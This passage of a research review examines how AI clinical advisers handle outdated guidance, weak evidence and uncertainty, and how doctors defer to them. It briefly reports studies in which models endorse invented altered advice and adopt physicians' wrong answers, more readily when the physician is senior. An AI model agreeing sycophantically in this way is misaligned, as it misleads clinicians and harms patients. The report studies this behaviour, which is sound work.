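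The seven models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Gemma 2 27B and Ministral 8B. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. The larger Qwen model endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. Ministral, a much smaller model, rejected the most altered advice, at 80%.

The researchers invented the "outdated" advice, so the models can't have remembered it from old guidelines. The result is better evidence that models agree too readily with what they are shown than that they lag behind research. This tendency could still matter after a reversal, when a doctor who hasn't heard about it asks an AI to confirm her usual plan.

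None of the three teams reported how doctors would do on the same questions. The studies of doctors measure how long a practice lasts, while the benchmarks measure the share of wrong answers, so comparing them can't show whether doctors or AI tools are slower to catch up.

### Does searching help?

Many AI tools now search for sources before answering, so a test of memory alone may exaggerate how outdated their advice is. Vladika and colleagues tested a very simple form of search by adding the abstract of the first PubMed result to each of the 512 changed questions. Scores rose for all five models tested this way, but GPT-4o still did poorly, improving from 31.1 to 39.8 on a 100-point scale (F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy).

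Guan and colleagues tested ToolUniverse and Biomni, more elaborate systems that let a model choose among biomedical search tools. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the current recommendation.

| Model | Without search | With ToolUniverse | With Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

GPT-5's score without search is higher here than in the main test, so only the comparisons within the table are informative. The largest gain was 5.6 points, and changes of about 1 point could easily be due to chance. In one failure the researchers examined, the system retrieved the correct guideline along with other documents, but the model chose the wrong answer. They attribute the error mainly to conflicts between the sources.

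Search can also make a model more likely to accept bad advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues gave models the two most relevant passages from a collection of current recommendations, and the correct passage was among them 92% of the time. All of these models became more likely to endorse current advice, but Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B became worse at rejecting the altered version. When Llama endorsed at least one of two contradictory recommendations, it endorsed both 70% of the time, up from 45% without the passages.

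These results may not apply to the tools doctors use now. None of the three teams tested OpenEvidence, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which Chandak and colleagues found to be more consistent. Newer models may be better at judging which of several documents is current, and that would remove much of the lag.

Even a perfect search would leave some cases unsettled. American guidelines kept their recommendation for routine beta-blockers after REDUCE-AMI found no benefit in patients with a preserved ejection fraction. An AI that retrieved both would have to choose between the guideline and the trial. A benchmark that treats the latest guideline as correct would penalize a model for following the trial, even if the guideline later changed.

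### One correction for every doctor

A company that corrects a shared tool can change the advice to all its users on the same day. Wu, Xu and colleagues argue that a tool that retrieves guidance from a separate collection can use a new guideline instantly, without retraining, though someone has to keep the collection up to date. They did not measure how quickly this would change care.

Suppose that 1,000 patients a year have a condition, and that without AI 900 of them get a useless treatment. After a trial shows that it doesn't work, its use declines steadily to zero over ten years, so another 4,500 patients get it. Now suppose that an AI tool recommends the treatment and determines 45% of decisions, as in the earlier hypothetical case of advice displayed for every patient. Before the trial, 945 patients a year get the treatment, 450 of them because of the AI. If the company corrects the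 tool a year after the trial, 450 more patients get the treatment because of the AI during that year. Use among the other 495 declines over ten years as before, which adds 2,475 patients. The total after the trial is 2,925, which is 1,575 fewer than without AI.

That benefit disappears if the tool also delays the trial by about 1.7 years, because each year of delay means that another 945 patients get the treatment. If the AI settled only 16.5% of decisions, a delay of about eight months would be enough, though a tool with less influence would probably delay the trial less. The calculation leaves out the 45 extra patients a year who get the treatment before the trial because of the AI, and counting them would make the tool look worse.

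Darbepoetin use fell after the FDA's warning, which is some evidence that a central announcement can change practice when a trial alone has not. But the fall was small, and insurers were also changing how they paid for these drugs around that time. A corrected AI tool would still not reach doctors who remember its old advice and don't ask again.

Changing advice quickly is harmful if the new advice is wrong. In 2001, a tool that recommended tight glucose control as soon as the first trial was published could have spread the practice to most intensive care units within months. American doctors' slow adoption spared many patients a treatment that the NICE-SUGAR trial later found to be harmful. A company could reduce this danger by waiting for a second trial before changing its tool's advice, but if it applied the same rule to reversals, the tool would take longer to stop recommending a harmful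 treatment.

### Training models to agree with experts

Developers can also reduce outdated advice by training a model to prefer current recommendations. Wu, Xu and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it to favour one of them. For each pair, training tries to minimize

−ln σ( β [ ln(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) ] )

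Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The original model gives an answer with probability p₀, and the model in training gives it with probability p. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that developers choose. The quantity falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. In this experiment, the preferred answer endorsed the current guideline. No term in the formula measures whether the treatment works, so the same training would strengthen a mistaken recommendation as well as it would a correct one.

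Training on expert ratings can have a similar effect. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote became the "clinician consensus preference". If a share q of physicians prefers an answer, the chance that most of a random three prefer it is

3q² − 2q³

This is 90% when q is 80%, and 97% when q is 90%. A view held by one physician in five would therefore win about one vote in ten, and a model trained to give the winning answer might produce that view even less often. The calculation applies only where physicians choose between answers based on the treatment each recommends. They may also prefer an answer because it is clearer or more complete.

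Other developers use rubrics, lists of criteria for scoring an answer. HealthBench, a test of AI health advice, drew on 262 physicians, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes training that rewards models for meeting a rubric, then evaluates them with physician-written rubrics as the gold standard. If the physicians share a mistaken belief about a treatment, a model whose answer correctly contradicts it could lose marks in both training and testing.

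Some researchers want to base benchmark criteria on something firmer than physicians' opinions. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence, and derives its own criteria from guidelines. Using guidelines should help catch outdated advice, but a model would still earn marks for repeating a guideline's mistake. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), clinicians linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to at least one source. If reviewers applied this rule strictly, they might notice that some standard treatments have little research behind them.

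The experiment by Wu, Xu and colleagues comes closest to measuring this effect in medicine. Preference training made three small models agree more with current guidelines, as intended, and combining it with retrieval reduced contradictory endorsements the most. The experiment does not show whether the training also makes models more confident in standard treatments that later turn out not to work.

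To test this, researchers would need treatments that trials overturned after a model's training data ended. For example, Llama 3.3's data end in December 2023, and the REDUCE-AMI trial of routine beta-blockers reported in 2024. Researchers could train the model on physicians' preferences from 2023 and check whether this increased its support for routine beta-blockers. They would need dozens of such reversals, along with treatments that later trials supported, to tell whether the training had made the model's judgement worse or only more conventional.

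## Can AI advice show that evidence is weak or disputed?

Morrisville's doctors began to question their tonsillectomy rate when Wennberg showed them that nearby towns operated less. An AI adviser could raise similar doubts, even if every doctor agreed, by showing how good the evidence for each recommendation is. That might make up for some of the lost disagreement if the AI can recognize weak evidence and doctors respond when it warns them.

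### What GRADE measures

Evidence certainty means how confident reviewers are in an estimated effect. Many guideline panels rate it with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The system grew out of an informal collaboration that began in 2000, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* It is the most widely adopted tool for grading evidence, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017).

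Reviewers rate the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials normally starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- **Risk of bias.** The studies have flaws, such as losing track of many patients.
- **Inconsistency.** Results differ between studies, and nobody can explain why.
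- **Indirectness.** The patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones in question.
- **Imprecision.** The studies had too few patients or events to rule out very different effects.
- **Publication bias.** Studies with unwelcome results are probably missing.

They can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely confounders would have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

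In 1998, before GRADE existed, pooled observational studies of hormone therapy found about 30% less heart disease among women who took it. Under GRADE, that evidence would have started as low certainty. The effect was too small to raise the rating, because reviewers usually want the risk to at least halve or double. A tool that displayed "low certainty" beside the estimate would have given doctors a reason to doubt it four years before the trial, even if all of them were prescribing hormones.

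GRADE panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, which they call strong or weak. The strength also depends on how benefits compare with harms, what patients value and what the treatment costs. A panel might strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if patients would probably die without it. It might only weakly recommend a drug that certainly prevents a few migraines a year but makes people gain weight, because patients will disagree about whether the benefit is worth the weight gain.

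Neither rating is the same as an AI model's confidence in its answer. A model can be nearly certain, and correct, that the evidence for a treatment is poor. It can also give the same recommendation ten times out of ten on a question that divides physicians, as most of the models in Chandak and colleagues' study did. An answer of "uncertain" doesn't always reflect the evidence either. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found that merely rewording the odds could produce or remove that answer.

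### Four messages that sound alike

A doctor who asks whether a treatment works may need any one of four answers. The table illustrates them with invented trial results, given as the change in deaths per 1,000 patients treated, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Message | Change in deaths per 1,000 | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of benefit | 30 fewer (20 to 40 fewer) | Offer the treatment |
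| Strong evidence of no difference | 0 (3 fewer to 3 more) | Stop, unless it helps in some other way |
| Little evidence | 10 fewer (60 fewer to 40 more) | Consider a trial |
| Live disagreement | 20 fewer (5 to 35 fewer) in one trial, 5 more (10 fewer to 20 more) in another | Find out why the results differ |

The phrase "no significant difference" describes both the second and the third row, although they need different responses. The mammography trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted as a reversal is closer to the third row because it did not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The statement "guidelines recommend it" could be true of every row.

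Experts can also disagree when there is plenty of evidence, because they differ about which patients it applies to or how large a benefit is worth having. An AI tool that reported only how certain the evidence is would miss this kind of dispute. But disagreement alone would not reveal all weak evidence, because doctors can agree on a poorly tested treatment. Most surgeons favoured tonsillectomy in the 1930s, although nobody had tested it in a randomized trial.

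### Can models recognize weak evidence?

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They gave 25 language models the studies behind 100 Cochrane systematic reviews and checked whether the models reached the reviewers' conclusions. Each of the 284 questions asked how one treatment compared with another on a given outcome, and the models had to answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect". "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers had analysed some data but could not draw a conclusion. The models received the full text of a study where it was freely available (114 of 329 articles) and otherwise the abstract.

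DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct (95% confidence interval, 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. On average, the models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference". Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty Cochrane's reviewers had assigned to the evidence.

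One question was whether daily testing of schoolchildren who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19 led to a different rate of infection than ten days of isolation. The only study found a rate of symptomatic infection 4% lower with testing, with an interval from 25% lower to 22% higher. Cochrane's reviewers called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and no model gave the correct answer. A doctor or head teacher who read "no difference" would think the question was settled.

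Polzak and colleagues also told the models to summarize each study's design and patients and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Extra training on medical text did not help either. The researchers conclude that, unlike human experts, the models lack scepticism about low-quality findings.

The comparison with humans is limited. Three clinicians from outside the research team, with an average of four years' experience, each answered 20 randomly chosen questions using the same material as the models. They took about ten minutes per question and averaged 71.7%, or 43 correct out of 60. With so few answers, the clinicians' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%, a range that overlaps with DeepSeek V3's. Their result is also a single overall score, so it doesn't show whether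 they were more sceptical of weak studies than the models.

Some of the other results are less informative than they look. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every study separately supported the review's conclusion and on 41% where none did, but DeepSeek V3 had also judged what each study supported. For a question with only one study, the model was asked nearly the same thing twice, so the method produces part of the gap. The link between accuracy and certainty also partly reflects the trouble with "uncertain effect", because questions with that answer are concentrated where certainty is low.

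The benchmark also merges some of the four messages. Its annotators labelled a conclusion "no difference" if the reviewers had written "no significant difference", and gave "may reduce" the same label as "reduces". A model could therefore get a perfect score even if it left out every hedge.

In one case, a model lost a mark for caution that later proved justified. A 2015 review covered three trials of closing a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes, and the benchmark's answer was "no difference". DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", citing one trial in which patients who actually had the procedure seemed to have fewer strokes. In 2017 two more trials, CLOSE and REDUCE, found that the procedure prevented strokes in selected patients.

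All 25 models came out between April 2024 and August 2025, before GPT-5, so the scores are a poor guide to current tools. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) later compared models with experts on papers about microbes that may cause cancer, and its results suggest that leniency varies between models. Where the ratings of evidence strength differed, two Gemini 2.5 models tended to be slightly more generous than the experts and GPT-5 slightly stricter. The models' lists of methodological weaknesses also overlapped a lot, more than the experts' lists did. If several tools overlook the same flaw, a doctor won't learn of it by consulting a second one.

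The difficulty may lie partly in how models express what they have learned. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers could recover evidence strength from models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, but not from the grades the models gave. If this holds for the models behind clinical tools, developers could estimate evidence strength from these representations instead of using the model's stated grade.

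Models may do worse on neglected questions. This matters because doctors most need a warning about treatments that few people study. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) found that each doubling of a Cochrane review's citations was associated with about 30% higher odds of a correct answer. By that pattern, a model that is right 60% of the time about one review would be right about 77% of the time about a review with eight times as many citations.

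### How caution disappears from summaries

A tool can find the right study and still lose the authors' caution when it summarizes the result. For example, it might shorten "the drug reduced pain in 80 patients in one hospital" to "the drug reduces pain", which is a claim about everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 chatbot summaries. Some chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human summarizers to overgeneralize, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, and newer models did worse than older ones.

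Chatbots told to be accurate were twice as likely to overgeneralize as those asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. Doctors can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a question helps, though the study it covers predates the models they use now.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpreted scientific claims that don't specify how many people they cover. The models interpreted the claims more broadly than their authors may have intended, which could partly explain why the models' summaries are too broad.

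How well a tool conveys doubt also depends on what it can read, and tools that can't get past a journal's paywall often have only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, where researchers usually put their reservations. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher.

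### Can software assign GRADE ratings?

A separate program could check the evidence and attach a rating to the advice. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested one called URSE on 115 Cochrane reviews of randomized trials. Its rating matched the human one in 63.2% of reviews. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.44:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The two reported figures imply that p_e was about 34%, so the program's agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

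URSE's accuracy was 97% for imprecision, 90% for differences between studies and 98% for the quality of the review's methods, but only 73% for risk of bias. If errors on the four components were independent and any one of them changed the final rating, about 62% of final ratings would be correct (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.73), which is close to the observed figure. Most of the error would then come from risk of bias, the component that depends most on judgement.

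Language models also have trouble assessing risk of bias. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgements matched Cochrane's for 57.5% of trials when the question was the effect of being assigned a treatment, and for 70% when it was the effect of keeping to it. But human reviewers often disagree about risk of bias too. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model's agreement with humans was well above the level reported for some pairs of human reviewers, though clearly below the roughly 80% that the best pairs reach.

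The people who maintain GRADE are building an official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies explicit decision rules under human oversight. When the paper was written, the team was still evaluating a first version and planned to add generative AI later. Methodologists quoted by the EBHC Conference doubt that AI can yet replace the judgement GRADE requires, although they are developing an AI instrument themselves.

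### OpenEvidence's letter grades

OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade feature, introduced in July 2026, automatically gives a letter grade to the quality of the research cited in an answer. OpenEvidence says that AI summaries of several sources tend to obscure differences in quality, and that the feature solves this problem. It also points out that formal reviews with graded evidence cover only a fraction of the questions doctors face.

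Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* gives the company's account of the method. The software first decides whether it can grade a question at all. It then scores the papers it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance, and a model combines the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply. The letters have these meanings:

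| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best designs achievable for the question, such as randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, including observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
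| D | Case reports, laboratory research or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade assigned |

The company's grading system is GRADE with some important changes. GRADE starts observational evidence about a treatment at low, but in the company's system such evidence can receive a B, which the company describes as moderate. The studies of hormone therapy would probably have qualified for a B, so a doctor in 1998 would have seen a fairly reassuring grade beside a benefit that the trial later contradicted.

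More seriously, a strong guideline recommendation can earn an A. Guideline panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, and they may keep a recommendation after a trial has cast doubt on it. If the software counts a guideline as top-grade evidence, the grade partly measures expert consensus, which doctors could mistake for proof. Answers for and against routine beta-blockers might both get an A, the first based on American guidelines and the second on REDUCE-AMI. The software may handle such cases better than the published description suggests, for example by marking answers down when sources conflict. Even then, a B would not show whether experts disagreed or the trials were small.

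No independent test of EvidenceGrade appears to have been published yet. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of studies of the service, searched only up to January 2026, six months before the feature appeared. Researchers could test it on questions from Cochrane reviews that are finished but not yet public, so that the software could not look up Cochrane's ratings. Among questions where Cochrane rated the evidence as low or very low certainty, the most important figure would be the share that EvidenceGrade graded A or B.

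### Do people respond to warnings about certainty?

An accurate label on the quality of evidence is useful only if it changes what doctors do. Two experiments with the general public suggest that leaving out the label also affects how people judge the evidence. In 2021 the psychologist Claudia Schneider and her colleagues showed 2,140 Americans versions of a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. People who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection less effective. People who saw no rating responded much like those who read that the quality was high. If doctors react the same way, AI advice that doesn't say how certain the evidence is will seem better supported than it is.

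The effects were small, and only one of the two experiments showed that the low rating made people say they were less likely to wear eye protection. Doctors may also respond differently, because they are trained to judge evidence and they see many more such labels.

Giving a numerical range seems to reduce trust in a number only slightly, and less than a vague verbal statement that the number is uncertain. Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues reported this in 2020 from five experiments, again with the public, on facts such as unemployment figures. This finding is a reason to write "10 fewer to 6 more" rather than "the effect is unclear".

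Showing doctors what their colleagues do can also reveal disagreement. In Nagendran and colleagues' sepsis experiment, however, peers' doses affected the spread of prescriptions much as the AI's recommendations did. Showing what most doctors choose could therefore encourage conformity, especially if the display omits why others choose differently.

An experiment could test whether showing uncertainty changes what doctors prescribe by giving them the same written case with different versions of the AI's advice. Some would see only the recommendation, and others would also see the certainty, the interval or the best argument against it. If 85% of doctors prescribed the treatment after seeing only the recommendation, about 120 doctors per group would be enough to detect a fall to 70%. The cases should include well-supported treatments too, because a warning that discouraged doctors from using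 those would do harm.

Such an experiment could also show how much variation a warning preserves. In the earlier example, where advice was displayed for every patient, doctors followed the AI in 50% of consultations and it settled 45% of decisions. If a certainty label led doctors to follow the AI in only 30% of consultations, the AI would settle 27% of decisions. Researchers comparing doctors with different habits would then need 1.9 times as many patients as without AI, instead of 3.3 times.

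### Rewriting one piece of advice

Suppose that a doctor asks whether to prescribe a beta-blocker to a patient who has just had a heart attack and whose ejection fraction is 55%. A tool might reply, "Yes. Guidelines recommend a beta-blocker after a heart attack." That is an accurate account of American guidelines, but it leaves out the trials. A fuller answer could read:

> Prescribing a beta-blocker and leaving it out are both reasonable, unless the patient needs one for another condition. Over about three and a half years, 83 in 1,000 similar patients without the drug died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure. The best estimate with the drug is 2 fewer per 1,000, and the range compatible with the trials is 10 fewer to 6 more. Certainty is moderate. The estimate comes from five randomized trials, but patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, and many patients did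 not keep to their assigned treatment. American guidelines from 2025 still recommend routine use. The senior author of one trial argues that the guidelines should stop recommending it for patients like this one, while critics say that the trials' weaknesses could hide a benefit. Patients with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49% seem to benefit. Today's registry search for trials now recruiting found [results, or "none"].

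The numbers come from a pooled analysis of 17,801 patients with ejection fractions of at least 50%. It found a hazard ratio of 0.97 (95% confidence interval, 0.87 to 1.07), which means that events occurred at 97% of the rate seen without the drug. If r is the risk without the drug and HR is the hazard ratio, the risk with it is roughly

1 − (1 − r)^HR

With r = 0.083, this gives 81 events per 1,000 patients, and 73 and 89 at the ends of the interval. The "moderate" rating only illustrates how a reviewer might apply GRADE, and a panel could defend "high".

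The answer combines two of the four messages, that the trials provide fairly strong evidence against a large benefit and that experts still disagree about what doctors should do. A single letter or the word "uncertain" would leave one of them out. The answer also gives the doctor something to discuss with the patient, who may care more about side effects than about a possible small benefit.

### Length, false balance and indecision

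The fuller answer is about 150 words longer than the short one, which adds about 40 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. A doctor who asks an AI about 12 treatment questions a month would spend about eight more minutes reading. If the record system displayed such an answer for each of 300 patients a month, the extra reading would take more than three hours, and most doctors would stop reading the answers.

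A tool could instead put the essentials in one sentence and keep the details a click away. But many doctors would never see the details. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, physicians exchanged few messages with the chatbot. So the opening sentence has to state the doubt: "Either choice is reasonable, because trials found no clear benefit at this ejection fraction, although American guidelines still recommend the drug."

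Reporting disagreement can also make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Almost any treatment has a critic, and a tool that gave equal space to someone who opposed insulin for type 1 diabetes would endanger patients. Requiring a minimum number of dissenting experts would have excluded early critics of tonsillectomy such as T. B. Layton, so it would be better to report the evidence each side relies on. Layton's opponents had no randomized trial, and a certainty rating would have reflected this even if few surgeons agreed with him. Opponents of insulin would have to account for an effect so large that it is obvious without a trial.

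Doctors may also hesitate when an answer gives them two reasonable options. For a patient with sepsis, delay could be worse than either choice, so advice for emergencies should name a default even when certainty is low. In less urgent cases, a doctor can ask which option the patient prefers, or do what she usually does. If many doctors follow habit, some of the variation that researchers use will remain, but patients' treatment will again depend partly on which doctor they see.

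## Would doubts about a standard treatment still lead to trials?

A warning that the evidence is weak can make a doctor doubt a treatment, but testing it requires somebody to notice a problem, persuade colleagues, show that the question is open, satisfy an ethics committee, find money and recruit patients. No published study appears to have followed doubts through these steps before and after doctors began using an AI adviser. The evidence comes instead from experiments on how doctors react to AI advice, and from older trials that had difficulty because doctors already felt sure of the answer.

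### Would doctors notice?

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians a series of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. Labels attributed to an AI falsely described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug's true effect was 50 percentage points.

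The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled barely sensitive. They then rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale where the correct answer was 50. Their average rating was 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. They may have overrated the drug in the first group because they treated nearly everyone in it. A physician who treats 27 of 30 patients has only three untreated patients for comparison. The label may also have raised the ratings directly.

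In another experiment by the same team, the drug had no effect on anyone. The physicians again trusted the labels and failed to realize that the drug was useless. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether doctors who use AI would notice an ineffective treatment. But the experiments had no comparison group without labels, so they don't show that the AI made physicians worse at noticing. Even without AI, people overestimate useless treatments when they give them often and patients often recover.

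A tool that follows consensus will usually agree with what a doctor already thinks, which could make her less likely to reconsider. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "false confirmation", in which a clinician's first view is wrong, the AI agrees with it, and the clinician looks no further. That research estimated that this happens in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. Having the AI explain its reasoning did not help much.

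### Do doctors challenge wrong advice?

Doctors often accept AI advice that is plainly wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. Very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. In another trial, wrong advice misled physicians even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. However, Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians believed it came from a human expert.

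Some of this apparent obedience is coincidence, because physicians can make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot*, a study of simulated consultations, found that physicians' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestions in 56.9% of cases when they saw the suggestions and in 40.4% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

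In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat difficult written cases of sepsis. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, while always following the AI would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, they often improved on it by choosing a treatment close to it. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians who saw a recommendation were drawn to the AI's exact plan about as much when it was poor as when it was good, and they did not do significantly better than physicians without AI.

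An important limitation of these experiments is that a panel of five specialists decided which sepsis treatments were optimal, so a physician who rejected the AI's bad advice was moving towards expert consensus. A doctor who questions a mistaken standard treatment has to reject advice that her colleagues and the guidelines also support. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a real treatment. A study could use an invented treatment with a mock guideline and weak mock trials, and test whether doctors who also have AI advice are less likely to ask for better evidence.

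More scepticism would not always help. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with an AI's diagnosis in 499 assessments. When they then accepted its diagnosis, they were right 95.9% of the time, and when they rejected it, they were right 31.7% of the time. A hospital with figures like these would reasonably discourage staff from overriding the AI on diagnosis. The danger is that staff could also start deferring to the AI when it recommends treatments that nobody has properly tested.

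### What the colonoscopy study measured

Sánchez's search found only one study that directly measured how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

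The endoscopists may have come to rely on the software, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. With the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier figure. Busier staff or different patients could explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

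A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced endoscopists showed no significant change either, after adjustment for differences between patients. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided performance was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

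Both studies measured how well endoscopists looked for polyps, which everyone involved agreed they should do. Neither measured willingness to question a treatment. An endoscopist could become worse at finding small polyps yet more doubtful that removing them helps patients, or could keep her skill without ever questioning whether it does. To measure scepticism, researchers would need to record other things, such as whether doctors propose questions for trials or agree to enrol their own patients.

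### Finding colleagues and showing that the question is open

A doctor with a doubt usually needs somebody to share it. If a fraction q of doctors would not give a standard treatment, the chance that at least one of her k colleagues is among them is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If 10% of doctors dissent from a standard treatment, a dissenting doctor with 20 colleagues has an 88% chance of finding a fellow dissenter among them. If an AI recommends the treatment and determines 45% of decisions, as in the earlier example of advice displayed for every patient, dissent falls to 5.5% and the chance to 68%. If the AI determines 90% of decisions, dissent falls to 1% and the chance to 18%. Conferences and online groups make this much less of an obstacle, because even at 1% dissent, a doctor in touch with 200 others would have an 87% chance of finding a fellow dissenter. Doctors may also follow the AI while privately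 doubting it, so opinions could remain more varied than prescriptions.

AI probably removes careless departures from guidelines more easily than deliberate ones. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time unaided and 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. They improved mainly by adding tests, treatments and referrals that they had left out. Many of these omissions were probably oversights, so correcting them would not remove any argument against a standard treatment.

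A doctor could also ask the AI whether her doubt is sound, but its agreement would be weak evidence that it is. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that models sometimes adopt a physician's wrong answer, and that the wrong answer is more persuasive when the physician is senior. The AI might therefore agree with a professor's doubt but repeat the guideline to a trainee who has the same doubt.

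The next obstacle is ethical approval. If AI advice persuaded the last doctors who doubted a treatment, clinical equipoise would disappear. An ethics committee that went by opinion could then conclude that no patient should go without the treatment, even though nobody had tested it, while one that went by the evidence could still approve a trial. The 1993 committee on the hormone trial expected the hormones to protect women's hearts but still judged the trial defensible. Nobody seems to have studied how ethics committees use AI, but a member would get a more useful answer by asking a chatbot which trials supported the treatment than by asking whether it was standard care.

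### Trials that convinced doctors nearly stopped

Even an approved trial can fail if doctors won't let their patients' treatment be assigned at random. Gordon Guyatt and his colleagues in Ontario tried to test the pulmonary artery catheter years before the ESCAPE trial. Their 1991 report covered only 33 patients, largely because doctors thought it wrong to deny a catheter to patients who seemed to need one. ESCAPE later enrolled 433. Connors's comparison of patients with and without the catheter appeared between the two trials and may have made doctors more willing to take part. If so, variation between doctors both raised the doubt and helped make a trial possible.

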